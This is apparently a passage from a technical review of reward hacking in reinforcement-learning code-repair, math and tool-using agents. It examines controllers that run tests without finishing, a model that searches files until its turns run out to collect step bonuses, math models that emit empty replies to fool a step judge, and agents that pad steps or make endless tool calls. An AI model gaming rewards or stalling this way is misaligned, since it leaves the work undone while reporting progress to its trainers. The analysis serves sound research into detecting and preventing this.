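| Direct call, temperature 0.2 | 0.816 | 0.793–0.828 | 1.00 |
| Direct call, temperature 0.7 | 0.793 | 0.759–0.862 | 1.00 |
| Cost-aware reward | 0.782 | 0.713–0.864 | 3.42 |
| Sparse reward | 0.736 | 0.690–0.782 | 4.84 |
| Hand-written routine | 0.724 | none (identical seeds) | 1.56 |
| Random actions | 0.483 | 0.425–0.644 | 3.17 |
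| Shaped reward | 0.000 | 0.000–0.000 | 9.04 |

The pass rates are interquartile means, here the average of the middle three results from five seeds. The controllers, the routine and the random baseline all ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the language model's output is.

The shaped controllers solved none of the 29 problems in any of the five seeds, while picking actions at random solved almost half. They also made more model calls than any other condition.

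The differences among the other conditions are too small to support conclusions. The cost-aware reward beat the sparse one by 4.6 percentage points, or 1.3 problems out of 29, and the intervals overlap. Neither controller improved on a single direct call to the language model. The direct call also had a much lower measured cost, although Wheeler and Lofwall used action counts from training for the trained controllers and counted only uncached calls for the baselines.

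The baseline is credible. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.1% for the same language model on HumanEval+ when it always picks the most probable token, close to the 81.6% that Wheeler and Lofwall measured at low temperature. To see whether the model was reciting memorised solutions, the students renamed every function. The direct call's score did not fall at temperature 0.2 and fell 2.3 points at 0.7. They left the written descriptions unchanged, so the test would not catch a model that recognised a problem from its description.

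The pass rate of 0.900 listed for one cost-aware seed looks wrong. It is impossible with 29 problems, since solving 26 gives 0.897 and solving 27 gives 0.931. It is possible with the 10 problems that Wheeler and Lofwall used for checks during training, so a figure from those checks may have ended up in the final table. A mistake here would matter little, because the interquartile mean drops the highest seed and remains 0.782 as long as the true score was at least 0.793.

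Wheeler and Lofwall first planned to use QuixBugs, another repair benchmark, but the language model could solve its problems by simply retrying. The sparse controller scored 1.000 there, with four seeds at 1.0 and one at 0.8. QuixBugs was too easy to separate good controllers from bad ones, so they switched to HumanEval+.

### From an early peak to zero

During training, Wheeler and Lofwall checked each policy on 10 of the 29 evaluation problems. Four of the five shaped seeds peaked at 0.8 to 0.9 around update 9, after roughly 600 steps. The fifth never scored above zero. By update 19 three of the four had fallen to zero, and the fourth fell to zero at update 29. All five then stayed at zero until the final update.

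They think the controller briefly learned the task and then learned that the bonuses yielded more reward. But the early peak may reflect the frozen model's ability more than anything the controller had learned. The sparse and cost-aware controllers reached 0.80 to 0.85 on the same check, and a direct call to the language model scores 0.79 on the full set. A controller can reach that level just by requesting an edit and then stopping.

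The change in behaviour is clearer. The upper part of the next table gives Wheeler and Lofwall's figures for the last five updates of training, and the lower part converts them into counts per episode. The counts of test runs and stops are this report's calculations, and the counts of model calls come from the results above.

| | Cost-aware | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs, share of actions | 8% | 31% |
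| Stops, share of actions | 19% | 4% |
| Mean episode length | 5.2 steps | 14.5 steps |
| Test runs per episode | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Stops per episode | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Model calls per episode | 3.4 | 9.0 |

Under the cost-aware reward, nearly every episode ended because the controller stopped. The shaped controller ran the tests about eleven times as often per episode and often did not stop at all. The shares of these actions varied little between seeds (standard deviations of at most 0.02), so all five controllers shifted in the same direction.

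Model calls made up about 62% of the shaped controller's steps, compared with 66% under the cost-aware reward. Because its episodes were longer, the shaped controller made many more model calls per episode, so the extra test runs did not simply replace work by the language model. It seldom submitted the result. Wheeler and Lofwall read individual episodes from the collapse and found that the controller had gradually shifted from a mixture of editing and checking to repeated test runs and new tests.

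The researchers had already tried to close one loophole. The first version of the reward gave 0.02 for every test run after an edit, including reruns on unchanged code. They changed it to reward only the first run after each edit, but all five seeds still collapsed. They attribute this to the other bonuses that remained available, and name test writing, refactoring edits and the removal of failing tests. Refactoring has no bonus of its own in the table, so it could increase the reward only by removing failures.

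### Which bonuses could pay for this

The reward amounts do not support the idea that the controller was farming the test bonus, although the rising share of test runs suggests it. After the patch, a second test run on the same code earns no bonus and incurs the penalty for repetition. Even if each of the 4.5 test runs per episode had followed a fresh edit, they would have earned 0.09 in total, while the cost-aware controller received a reward of 1 on more than three quarters of its evaluation problems. If the bonuses made failure rewarding, most of that reward came from other entries in the table.

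The totals below are the author's own calculations for some extreme episodes. They assume that five visible tests fail at the start, that the repetition penalty applies when the same action occurs twice in a row, and that rewards are not discounted.

| Episode | Total reward | Program repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests 20 times | −0.38 | no |
| Alternate useless edits and test runs, ten rounds | 0.20 | no |
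| Write 20 valid tests, none of which catches the bug | 0.62 | no |
| Edit, run tests, stop | 1.27 | yes |
| Write 20 valid tests that all catch the bug | 2.62 | no |
| Write 17 such tests, then edit, run tests, stop | 3.50 | yes |

The bonus for a test that catches the bug is the most dangerous item on the list because the controller can earn it only while the bug is still there. Together with the bonus for a valid test, it brings the reward to 0.15, or 0.13 after the penalty for repetition. The controller therefore gains from leaving the program broken, which is a stronger conflict than the usual incentive to delay stopping, where it gains from continuing to work on a fixed program.

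The 2.62 is an upper limit. The controller can only prompt the language model to write a test, and the model may well repeat an earlier test or write one that misses the bug. If all but the first of the 20 tests counted as redundant, the total would fall by another 0.38. Still, eight or nine bug-catching tests in an episode would earn as much reward as a working fix.

The bonus for removing failing tests has a different weakness. Because the table lists no penalty for making tests fail again, it permits the reward cycle described in the previous section. The controller has no action for deliberately damaging code, but a language model that samples its edits at temperature 0.7 will sometimes damage working code by accident. Continuing to request edits could therefore yield a net reward on average, even when the program was already correct.

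This does not explain the test runs, which earn almost no reward. The environment may update the number of failing tests only when the controller runs them. The test run would then receive the 0.05 reward for each failure an earlier edit had removed, and PPO would reinforce running tests. The reward table lists the events and their values but does not show which action receives each reward.

Test runs may also have been safe filler. A test run cannot introduce a syntax error or break the code, and placing one between two other actions avoids the penalty for repetition. After running one, the agent can also stop later without being penalized for not having tested. The agent could therefore learn to run tests more often merely because they keep the episode going while other actions earn the bonuses.

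As a rough check on the whole explanation, suppose the shaped controller received no outcome reward during training. To match the 0.78 reward from the cost-aware controller's pass rate, it would have needed 0.054 per step over 14.5 steps. That is slightly more than the bonus for one valid new test at every step, but only 62% of its steps called the language model, so ordinary new tests would not have been enough. The controller would have needed a good number of bug-catching tests or removed failures, and either is possible.

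Wheeler and Lofwall's report has no curve of the shaped return over training, which would decide the matter, and the falling pass rate alone does not establish reward hacking. If the shaped return fell together with the pass rate, the collapse was a failure of optimisation rather than an exploit, perhaps because a short and noisy run produced a bad policy. Fan and colleagues do show both curves for a different process reward, a trained model's score for the quality of written reasoning. When they simply added that score to the total reward, the score approached its maximum within 50 training steps while performance on coding problems stagnated. Wheeler and Lofwall cite an earlier version of that work as the same kind of failure, but it did not reward actions such as running tests.

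### How a modest tilt could become a total failure

The action counts also fit poorly with a pass rate of exactly zero. An episode can contain at most one stop, so if stops make up 4% of actions and episodes average 14.5 steps, about 58% of episodes end with a stop and the other 42% reach the cap. (These calculations are also this report's own.) Wheeler and Lofwall, however, write that by update 19 the controller almost never stopped voluntarily and reached the cap in most episodes. Rounding does not explain the difference, since a true share between 3.5% and 4.5% would still put only 35% to 49% of episodes at the cap. Both could be true if the controller stopped more often again later in training, because the counts come from the last five updates.

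The figures look like those of a controller that stops at random with a low probability. A fixed 4% chance of stopping at each step would send 44% of episodes to the cap and give a mean length of 14.0 steps, close to the observed 14.5. The policy also hadn't narrowed much, as its entropy was 1.839, still 88% of the value for uniformly random choice.

The shaped controllers failed all 145 evaluation attempts, 29 for each seed, although such a controller should succeed fairly often. More than half of its episodes end with a stop, after an average of about ten or eleven steps in which the language model has several chances to fix the program. The random controller passed 48% of the time with the same model. If each attempt had even a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 145 failures would be about 0.0006.

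In a caption, Wheeler and Lofwall note that the action counts come from "training-time stochastic rollouts, not deterministic eval-time trajectories", which suggests an explanation. During training, the controller samples each action according to its probability. If "deterministic" means that the controller always takes the most probable action in evaluation, an action with a 4% chance may never occur. Suppose running the tests has a 31% probability in every state and every other action is less likely. A controller that samples its actions would still edit, write tests and sometimes stop, but a deterministic one would run the tests twenty times and leave the program unchanged.

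The real policy depends on the state, so the leading action may change during an episode, and the averages do not show how. But a policy will reach the cap on every problem if stopping never becomes the leading action, and a moderate preference for other actions is enough to cause this.

The other controllers' scores support this reading. The sparse controller's entropy was 94.7% of the maximum, and 15% of its actions were stops, close to the 12.5% expected from uniformly random choice. Yet it scored 0.736 in evaluation, while the random controller scored 0.483. Sampling from a policy so close to random would be unlikely to produce a gap of 25 points. Always taking the most probable action could, because the controller would then take a sensible action every time it even slightly preferred one.

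It would also explain why the collapse was so abrupt. Wheeler and Lofwall initialised the controller with all eight actions almost equally likely. A small update to such a policy can change which action is most likely, so the deterministic score can drop from 0.8 to zero even though the probabilities have barely changed. The seed that never scored above zero may have started with the wrong action as the most likely one.

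*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluating a policy in this way as common practice: the policy learns by choosing at random, and its deterministic version is deployed. The known risk is that the deterministic version gets stuck in a loop. In an example from *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), a deterministic policy without memory follows the same path through a binary tree every time, so it can never visit both goals. Wheeler and Lofwall's controller has a little memory, since it receives its last three actions and the number of steps taken. It can use these to break out of a loop, but only if training has taught it to.

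Language models show a similar gap between sampled and deterministic behaviour. In *Athanor*, a 2026 system in which AI agents research how to train language models, one agent examined the answers of a model that always chose its most probable token. On a set of logic puzzles, 292 answers (58%) hit the length limit, and 238 of those had fallen into a loop. Answers sampled with some randomness rarely looped, so RL on sampled answers did not fix the problem. The agent then generated a quarter of the training answers deterministically, so that loops appeared in training and received a low reward. These loops were repeated text rather than repeated test runs, but they show that a failure can be nearly absent from training samples and common in evaluation.

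If the explanation is right, the zero in the results table makes the trained policy look worse than it was, and may be the wrong number to cite as evidence of reward hacking. A controller that ran the tests twenty times in evaluation would earn −0.38 under the shaped reward, much less than for a genuine repair, so it would not be exploiting the reward. Any exploit took place in the sampled training episodes.

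The verification bonuses harmed even the sampled controller. It reached the cap in 42% of episodes, and such episodes earn no outcome reward, so it could have succeeded in at most 58%. Under the cost-aware reward, nearly all episodes ended with a stop. Wheeler and Lofwall measured the shift towards more testing and less stopping during training, so it does not depend on how they ran the evaluation.

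"Deterministic" in the caption might mean only that the researchers cached the language model's answers so that identical requests would return identical text. The 145 failures would then need another explanation. Evaluating the final controllers once with sampled actions and once with the most probable action would settle the question with little computation.

### Limits of the experiment

Wheeler and Lofwall tested one bundle of eight reward terms in one environment, and they explicitly do not claim that every dense process reward is exploitable. Some of the work they cite avoids the collapse, for instance with outcome gating, which they did not try.

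They patched the bonus for test runs but did not remove any term individually, so the experiment cannot show whether the bug-catching bonus, the bonus for removing failures or some combination caused the collapse. A natural next step would be to train with the full bundle and with eight versions that each omit one term. At 4,000 steps per seed, this would take modest compute compared with training a language model.

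The runs were short, and with more training the sparse controller might have started to learn. The shaped controller might also have recovered, since the best policy under its reward still repairs the program before the cap, as the last row of the table of extreme episodes illustrates. Its long flat stretch at zero is weak evidence that the collapse was permanent, because the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run, and a policy that can hardly change will keep its score whether or not the reward favours it.

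The evaluation set was not fully independent either. Wheeler and Lofwall did not train on the 29 problems, but they checked results on them throughout training, which could have influenced their choice of settings and checkpoints. They left the other 29 problems unused. Choosing settings and checkpoints this way could have slightly inflated the scores of the sparse and cost-aware controllers. It cannot explain the shaped controller's zero, because selecting for good scores would not produce a zero.

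They also acknowledge that they ran only five seeds, fewer than the ten or more recommended for the statistical method they followed. This makes the difference of a few points between the sparse and cost-aware rewards less certain, but it matters much less for the collapse, which occurred in every seed.

The controller's size is a more serious restriction. A network with 6,729 parameters that takes 30 numbers as input cannot process an error message or detect that it has just written the same test three times. Wheeler and Lofwall expect the failure to persist or grow stronger in larger controllers, because they attribute the loophole to the reward, not the network. However, they trained only one size. A language model could time its final stop better, but it could also find the bug-catching bonus much faster.

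## Training runs in which language models collected step rewards instead of finishing

Wheeler and Lofwall found that their small controllers stopped repairing programs under a reward that included verification bonuses, but they left open whether a language model would do better. The closest evidence comes from *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), in which Sun, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, to resolve GitHub issues. The model learned to search through files until its turns ran out.

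The model works in a container that holds the faulty repository. It has up to 15 turns, and on each one it writes some reasoning and makes one call to a shell, a file editor, a web search or a submit tool that ends the episode. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 3,000 episodes from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then ran 100 training steps of GRPO on the same pool of 457 issues. They evaluated it on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and on 50 Linux kernel crash bugs from the kBench benchmark.

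### The price of a turn

The model receives one outcome reward per episode and up to three bonuses on every turn.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Episode ends without a submission | −2 |
| Model submits an unchanged repository | −1 |
| Model submits a patch that fails the tests | 0 |
| Model submits a patch that passes | 10 |
| Call has the right format (each turn) | 0.1 |
| Call runs without an error (each turn) | 0.1 |
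| Call uses the shell, the editor or submit (each turn) | 0.2 |
| Call uses the web search (each turn) | 0.1 |

None of the bonuses concerns testing. A valid call earns 0.4 whether it edits the faulty line or lists a directory.

Sun and colleagues' baseline added all the rewards together. They don't state whether the bonuses were summed over the turns or averaged, and the figures here assume a sum. An agent that makes 15 valid calls and never submits then earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4.0. Submitting a failing patch on turn $n$ earns $0.4n$, which is less than 4.0 before turn 10. On turn 5 it earns 2.0, half as much as stalling.

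A working patch on turn 5 would earn 12.0, but before RL the model solved only 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified issues. At that rate, the reward of 10 adds only 0.02 to the expected value of a submission, a twentieth of the bonus for one more turn. Golubev and colleagues' model solved about 20% of such issues before RL. A model of that strength would break even by submitting on turn 5, with 2.0 from the bonuses and an average of 2.0 from the outcome.

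Suppose GRPO compares four attempts at the same issue, all of which fail. One submits a bad patch on turn 5, one submits an unchanged repository on turn 6, one submits a bad patch on turn 8, and one searches files for all 15 turns. Their rewards are 2.0, 1.4, 3.2 and 4.0, which give advantages of about −0.64, −1.23, 0.54 and 1.33, so GRPO most strongly reinforces the attempt that never submitted.

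If the bonuses were averaged instead of summed, stalling would earn −1.6 and a failing patch 0.4, so the reward would not favour stalling. The model's behaviour in training fits a sum.

### Rising reward and vanishing submissions

With the rewards added together, the share of SWE-bench Verified attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% before RL to 19.4% after 25 training steps, 12.4% after 50, 9.0% after 75 and 1.4% after 100. The share in which the model changed the repository before submitting fell from 19.6% to 0.2%. On the kernel bugs both rates reached zero.

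A low submission rate alone would not establish reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not trained on these bonuses, submitted in 18.8% and 19.6% of their attempts on the same benchmark. The training curves are better evidence because Sun and colleagues plotted each part of the reward separately. The step bonuses drove total reward up while the outcome reward fell. Wheeler and Lofwall's report has no such curves.

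The outcome reward did little to offset the incentive to collect step rewards. In evaluation before RL, 52.4% of attempts ended without a submission, 28.0% submitted an unchanged repository and 19.6% submitted a changed one, which implies an average outcome reward of about −1.31. After 100 training steps, the average was about −1.98. The model lost less than 0.7 by almost never submitting, and two extra turns at 0.4 each would more than offset that loss.

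The model often ran `grep`, which searches files for a string, repeatedly until it reached the turn limit. In one episode, about a fault in the astronomy library astropy, its first three calls search for a function and the next six view files, although the issue names the module containing the function. In another, it tries to open a Windows path copied from the user's error message, on a Linux machine, and then lists directories and installed packages. Neither episode includes an edit in the nine turns that Sun and colleagues print. They describe such commands as "safe" because the model can easily call them, even though they don't help fix the issue. An edit is slightly riskier under this reward, since a wrong argument causes an error and forfeits 0.1.

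An agent could still earn more by submitting late than by stalling to the end. Searching for 14 turns and then submitting would earn 5.0 with an unchanged repository, or 6.0 with any edit along the way. The trouble may be when the model submits, as with a bonus for test runs. If it submits a failing patch with a 5% probability on every turn, its expected reward is about 3.4, compared with 4.0 for never submitting.

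In a printed DeepSeek-V3 episode, the environment gives the current turn number after each call. If the smaller model saw the same counter, it didn't learn to use it within 100 training steps. This is some evidence against the idea that a language model would count its turns and so avoid collecting step rewards instead of finishing, though a model this small is a weak test.

### Withholding the bonuses from failed attempts

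Sun and colleagues' remedy was gated reward accumulation, a form of outcome gating in which the model keeps its step bonuses only if the outcome reward clears a set value, called the gate, which was 0 in their main run. On each turn, a second gate withholds the bonuses for tool choice and execution if the tool call doesn't parse.

The description of the first gate is inconsistent. According to the text, an attempt loses its bonuses if it submits nothing or leaves the repository unchanged. But the formula removes the bonuses whenever the outcome reward is at or below the gate, so a failing patch would lose them too, because its reward and the gate are both 0. Changing "at or below" to "below" would make the formula match the text, but the second gate would then never close, because that gate is also 0 and a call that doesn't parse scores 0.

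The two versions create different incentives. The table gives the total reward for an episode of 15 valid calls, again assuming that bonuses accumulate.

| End of the episode | Rewards simply added | Gate as in the text | Gate as in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No submission | 4.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Unchanged repository | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Failing patch | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Working patch | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

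Both versions remove the reward for stalling without a submission. Under the text's version, an agent can still earn a total of 6.0 by making a trivial edit, reading files until the last turn and then submitting. Under the formula, this strategy earns nothing, but the step bonuses almost disappear from training because only one attempt in 500 would qualify. Sun and colleagues report that the step rewards rose together with the outcome reward in the gated run. This suggests that the run used the text's version, unless their curves show the bonuses before the gate is applied.

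The gated model submitted far more often. The next table gives percentages of all attempts on SWE-bench Verified. The middle two columns separate submissions by whether the model had changed anything.

| Training | Submitted | With changes | Without changes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 47.6 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| Added rewards, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0 | 23.8 | 43.2 | 0.2 |
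| Gated, 50 steps | 79.0 | 22.2 | 56.8 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 71.4 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 63.4 | 0.2 |

The gate got the model to submit again, but not to repair the code. The submission rate rose by 46.2 percentage points between the start of RL and step 75, and 43.4 of those points were submissions in which the model had not changed the repository. By step 100 the model was changing the repository less often than before RL. It had mostly learned to submit an empty patch, which earned −1, instead of submitting nothing, which earned −2, so even the outcome reward could rise without any progress on the issues.

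It is unclear why the model didn't make edits. Any edit scores higher than an empty patch under both versions of the gate, by 1.0 under the formula and by up to 7.0 under the text. Editing a file correctly may be hard for a model this small, while calling the submit tool is easy. On the kernel bugs, the share with changes rose from 12% to 42% at step 75, but the model solved none of them.

The abstract makes the results look slightly better than they are because it pairs the best values from different checkpoints. The 93.8% submission rate comes from step 75, and the 23.8% modification rate comes from step 25.

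Sun and colleagues also compared four gate settings. They describe a gate of −2 as always granting the bonuses, −1 as requiring a submission, 0 as requiring a changed repository, and 10 as requiring a working fix. At −2, the submission and modification rates fell to zero after 75 steps, and lower gates generally led to degradation more often. At 10, both rates improved more slowly than at −1. They conclude from this that step bonuses can be useful.

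The step bonuses may have contributed little. In the run with a gate of 10, almost no attempt could earn them, so the model was in effect training on the outcome values alone, and it still improved. Much of the recovery may therefore come from the graded penalties for empty and missing patches. A run with the outcome reward and no step bonuses would settle this.

The experiment shows a language model losing the habit of submitting. It cannot show whether step bonuses would destroy an existing ability to repair code, because the model could hardly repair anything before RL. The best evidence on that question comes from mathematics, where the models could already do the task.

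### Step scores in mathematics

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had previously averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. A second model, trained on human labels, scored each step of a solution and gave negative scores to steps it classified as wrong. When RL maximised the sum of these scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the benchmark average had dropped to about 30%.

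The paper attributes this to summing step scores, which can reward a good opening despite later errors. In one of its training examples, a solution with a wrong answer has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Each step receives credit for its own score plus all later scores. Before the algorithm subtracts a baseline, the planning steps have advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps have negative ones. Training on such examples makes planning more likely and calculation less likely, until the model plans without solving anything.

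Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and $w$ is the step with the lowest one, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice they approximate the minimum by giving low scores much more weight than high ones. In the same example, this gives every step a negative advantage, with the largest, −0.32, at the first error. The model gains nothing by adding more good steps, because they cannot raise the minimum.

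With minimum-based credit and no reward for correct answers, the average reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3%. All three figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. The summed version, whose step rewards favoured unfinished work, still collapsed at step 25 even when correct answers were rewarded on the same tenth of the problems.

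Minimum-based credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run that used only step scores, the number of correct answers dropped sharply at training step 270 while the scores kept rising. The model had begun to give replies such as "Thank you." or empty replies. The judge scores text from left to right, so it can give a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their runs without a correct-answer reward, so they recommend including some verified answers.

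A bounded step reward can also go wrong. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used the same mathematics model with a judge that marks each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the two:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

$k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct, and $y$ is 1 if the judge accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The step part is at most 0.4, however long the solution is. Yet the average number of steps grew steadily along with the training reward. On one problem, the solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270, as the model split simple additions into several smaller calculations.

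The extra steps make errors a smaller share of the total. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the correct fraction from 18/19 to 38/39 and adds about 0.011 to the reward. This small difference matters when the judge gives all attempts in a group the same verdict, because the correct fraction is then the only thing that distinguishes them, and GRPO enlarges the difference by dividing by the standard deviation. Of the four reward designs that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one had the lowest accuracy.

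Another of their designs divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model responded by putting its entire solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps. Normalising by length is therefore a risky way to correct for padding, because the agent also controls how it divides its work into steps.

The most accurate design reinforced only steps whose mark agreed with the verdict on the whole solution. It scored 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for using the verdict alone. When Rahman and colleagues trained a model with this design but without a penalty on steps, its solutions kept getting longer, partly because the judge found few errors in long solutions.

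### Extra calls that cost nothing

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry experiment in which an agent answers questions by calling tools, for instance to look up a compound's identifier and then its molecular weight. Each question comes with a reference list of the calls it needs, 3.15 on average. Dariani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 steps, without a supervised warm-up, and rewarded it for recall, the share of the needed calls that it makes with the right arguments. The reward included no separate bonus for making additional calls.

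The trained agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes it used up its budget without giving an answer. The paper does not explain why the average is higher than the stated budget of 16 calls. The agent's recall of the needed tools rose from 86.2% before training to 98.3% after, while the share of its calls that matched the reference list fell from 85.1% to 19.7%.

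This reward gave the agent no incentive to stop. An unnecessary call carried no penalty and might happen to match the list, and the final answer did not affect the reward. Scoring useless steps at zero is therefore too lenient when the agent gains nothing by finishing.

The remedy was to include precision, the share of the agent's calls that belong on the list. Dariani and colleagues combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ in the usual F1 score:

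$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a question needs three calls and the agent makes 18 calls that include all three, recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is about 0.29. Making just the three needed calls scores 1. With each of the three rewards that included a precision term, the agent stayed within 0.1 of the reference number of calls and always answered. A separate judge accepted 60.0% of answers after training with the adopted version, a modest gain from 54.0% before training. Because the runs differed only in the reward, the comparison isolates the cause of the endless calling unusually well.

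### Step rewards that helped for a while

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent inspects footage with a set of tools and eventually commits an edit, which receives the outcome score. One model judged each turn, and the outcome score came from a different model, from fixed rules or from both, depending on the task. The advantage of the action on turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

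$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

where the first term compares the finished edit with those of other attempts at the same task, and the second compares the judge's score for this turn with its scores for the same turn in those attempts. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

Early in training, the step scores improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its step scores kept rising, but it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell.

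Each action received credit only for its own score, so this reward did not accumulate over turns as Sun and colleagues' bonuses probably did. The agent could still have an incentive to delay if the judge scored one more careful inspection above committing an edit. Another inspection can look sensible on its own but be the wrong choice when the agent has already inspected enough, and comparing actions turn by turn may not reveal this.

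To fix this, Zhao and colleagues phased out the step scores. They kept the scores' weight, $\lambda$, at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates, lowered it to zero over the next ten, and then trained on the outcome alone. The overall score was 0.284 before training, 0.413 with only the outcome reward, and 0.447 with the decaying weight. Training with a fixed weight scored lower than training with only the outcome reward on three of the four task types.

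The exception was Fine Cut, which covers sound and transitions and has the longest episodes, averaging 87 turns before training. On these tasks, training with the outcome reward alone scored 0.201, while adding step rewards scored 0.239 with a fixed weight and 0.293 with a decaying weight. Step rewards were most useful where the delay before the outcome was longest, even though the fixed weight also led to hacking. These scores come from only 26 validation tasks, each attempted four times.

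*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer by either clicking through the screen or calling text-based tools. The tools are often faster, but the agent rarely used them. A dense bonus for tool calls raised its rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33, and the change persisted when the model always chose its most probable output. The bonus did not cause the collapse seen elsewhere, but the agent's accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve, and trying a broad range of settings didn't help.

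Tool use was a poor proxy because a call can run without an error and still accomplish nothing. For example, a find-and-replace command may report success after replacing no text. The bonus taught the agent to call tools more often, but not how to call them correctly. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents need a training signal for what a tool call means. They did raise accuracy by training the agent with the same reduced set of screenshots that it would have in use.

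### Differences from code repair

In these runs, models farmed bonuses more when finishing was worth less to them, as the shaping theory predicts. The models that failed most completely to finish were Sun and colleagues' model, which could expect almost no reward from submitting a patch, and the chemistry agent, whose answer had no effect on its reward. Rahman and colleagues made 0.6 of the reward depend on the verdict, so their model still had a reason to solve the problem, although it padded its solutions. A repair agent that already fixes many bugs is therefore better protected against bonus farming than Sun and colleagues' model was, but its incentive to finish would be just as weak on issues it cannot solve.

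None of the runs specifically rewarded running or writing tests. This matters because a repair agent can learn from a test run that its patch is wrong, so some extra testing may raise its success rate, while searching for the same string a tenth time does not.

The chemistry remedy is hard to transfer to code repair because it needs a list of the correct calls. A repair task usually comes with a reference patch and tests instead, and many different sequences of actions can lead to a working fix. Minimum-based credit needs a quality score for each step, but the value of a test run depends on what the agent already knows. Gating and a decaying weight are easier to apply, since they require only an outcome check and a schedule. Zhao and colleagues' schedule also lets a model benefit from step rewards before it first succeeds, whereas a gate that requires a working fix would withhold them until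 then.

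## What the action records of repair agents can show

When an agent's reward keeps rising but its success rate stalls, developers can look for the cause in its logs. Each log lists the actions of one episode in order, and counts over many logs can show whether the agent is testing more, editing less or no longer submitting. These counts are easy to compute, but they depend on how the developer labels commands and which total the developer divides by. Legitimate debugging can also produce the same numbers as bonus farming.

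### Test runs as a share and as a count

In two invented episodes on the same bug, the agent can take at most 20 actions. Early in training, it reads, edits, tests, edits, tests and submits. Late in training, it reads, edits, tests, reads twice and tests again. It then goes through three rounds of three reads and a test, and reads twice more before the cap ends the episode.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
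| Actions | 6 | 20 |
| Test runs | 2 | 5 |
| Test runs as a share of actions | 33% | 25% |
| Test runs with no edit since the last one | 0 | 4 |
| Ending | submitted | hit the cap |

The agent runs the tests more than twice as often as it used to, and four of the five runs check code that it has not changed since the previous run. The share of test runs fell only because reading grew even faster, so the share alone would wrongly suggest that the agent tests less. In Wheeler and Lofwall's experiment, the two measures happened to agree. The share of test runs was 8% under the cost-aware reward and 31% under the shaped one, and the count per episode was also higher under the shaped reward.

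The share of actions that are test runs also depends on whether we pool the actions from all episodes or average the episodes' shares. Suppose a 5-step episode has two test runs and a 20-step episode has sixteen. Pooling the actions gives 18 out of 25, or 72%, while averaging the two shares gives 60%. Pooling gives long episodes more weight, so a few very long ones with many test runs can make the policy appear to test much more than it does in most episodes.

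### Stopping and the step cap

The share of stops is a poor measure of willingness to stop. An episode contains at most one stop, so the share falls whenever episodes get longer, for whatever reason. The chance of stopping at each step is more informative:

$$h_t = \frac{\text{episodes that stop at step } t}{\text{episodes still running at step } t}$$

This figure can mislead when it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the agent submits with probability 0.5 at every step on easy tasks and 0.05 on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Among episodes still running, the chance of submitting is 27.5% at the first step and about 8% at the fifth. The chance falls because most of the easy episodes have ended by then, even though the agent's behaviour on each kind of task never changes.

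The share of attempts that reach a cap depends on where the developer sets it, and an agent may face several caps at once. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, limited each training attempt to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes. A rise in cut-off attempts could therefore come from more turns, longer test output or a slow machine. The agent may also have fixed the bug before it was cut off, and a developer can check this by grading the code it left behind.

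### Repetition, transitions and entropy

A count of repeated commands depends on how a repeat is defined. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 repair attempts and counted a repeat when an agent issued the same failing command twice in a row. This rule detects agents that are stuck on an error but misses repeated commands that succeed. It would miss most of the file searches that Sun and colleagues' model ran until it had no turns left, as well as reruns of a passing test.

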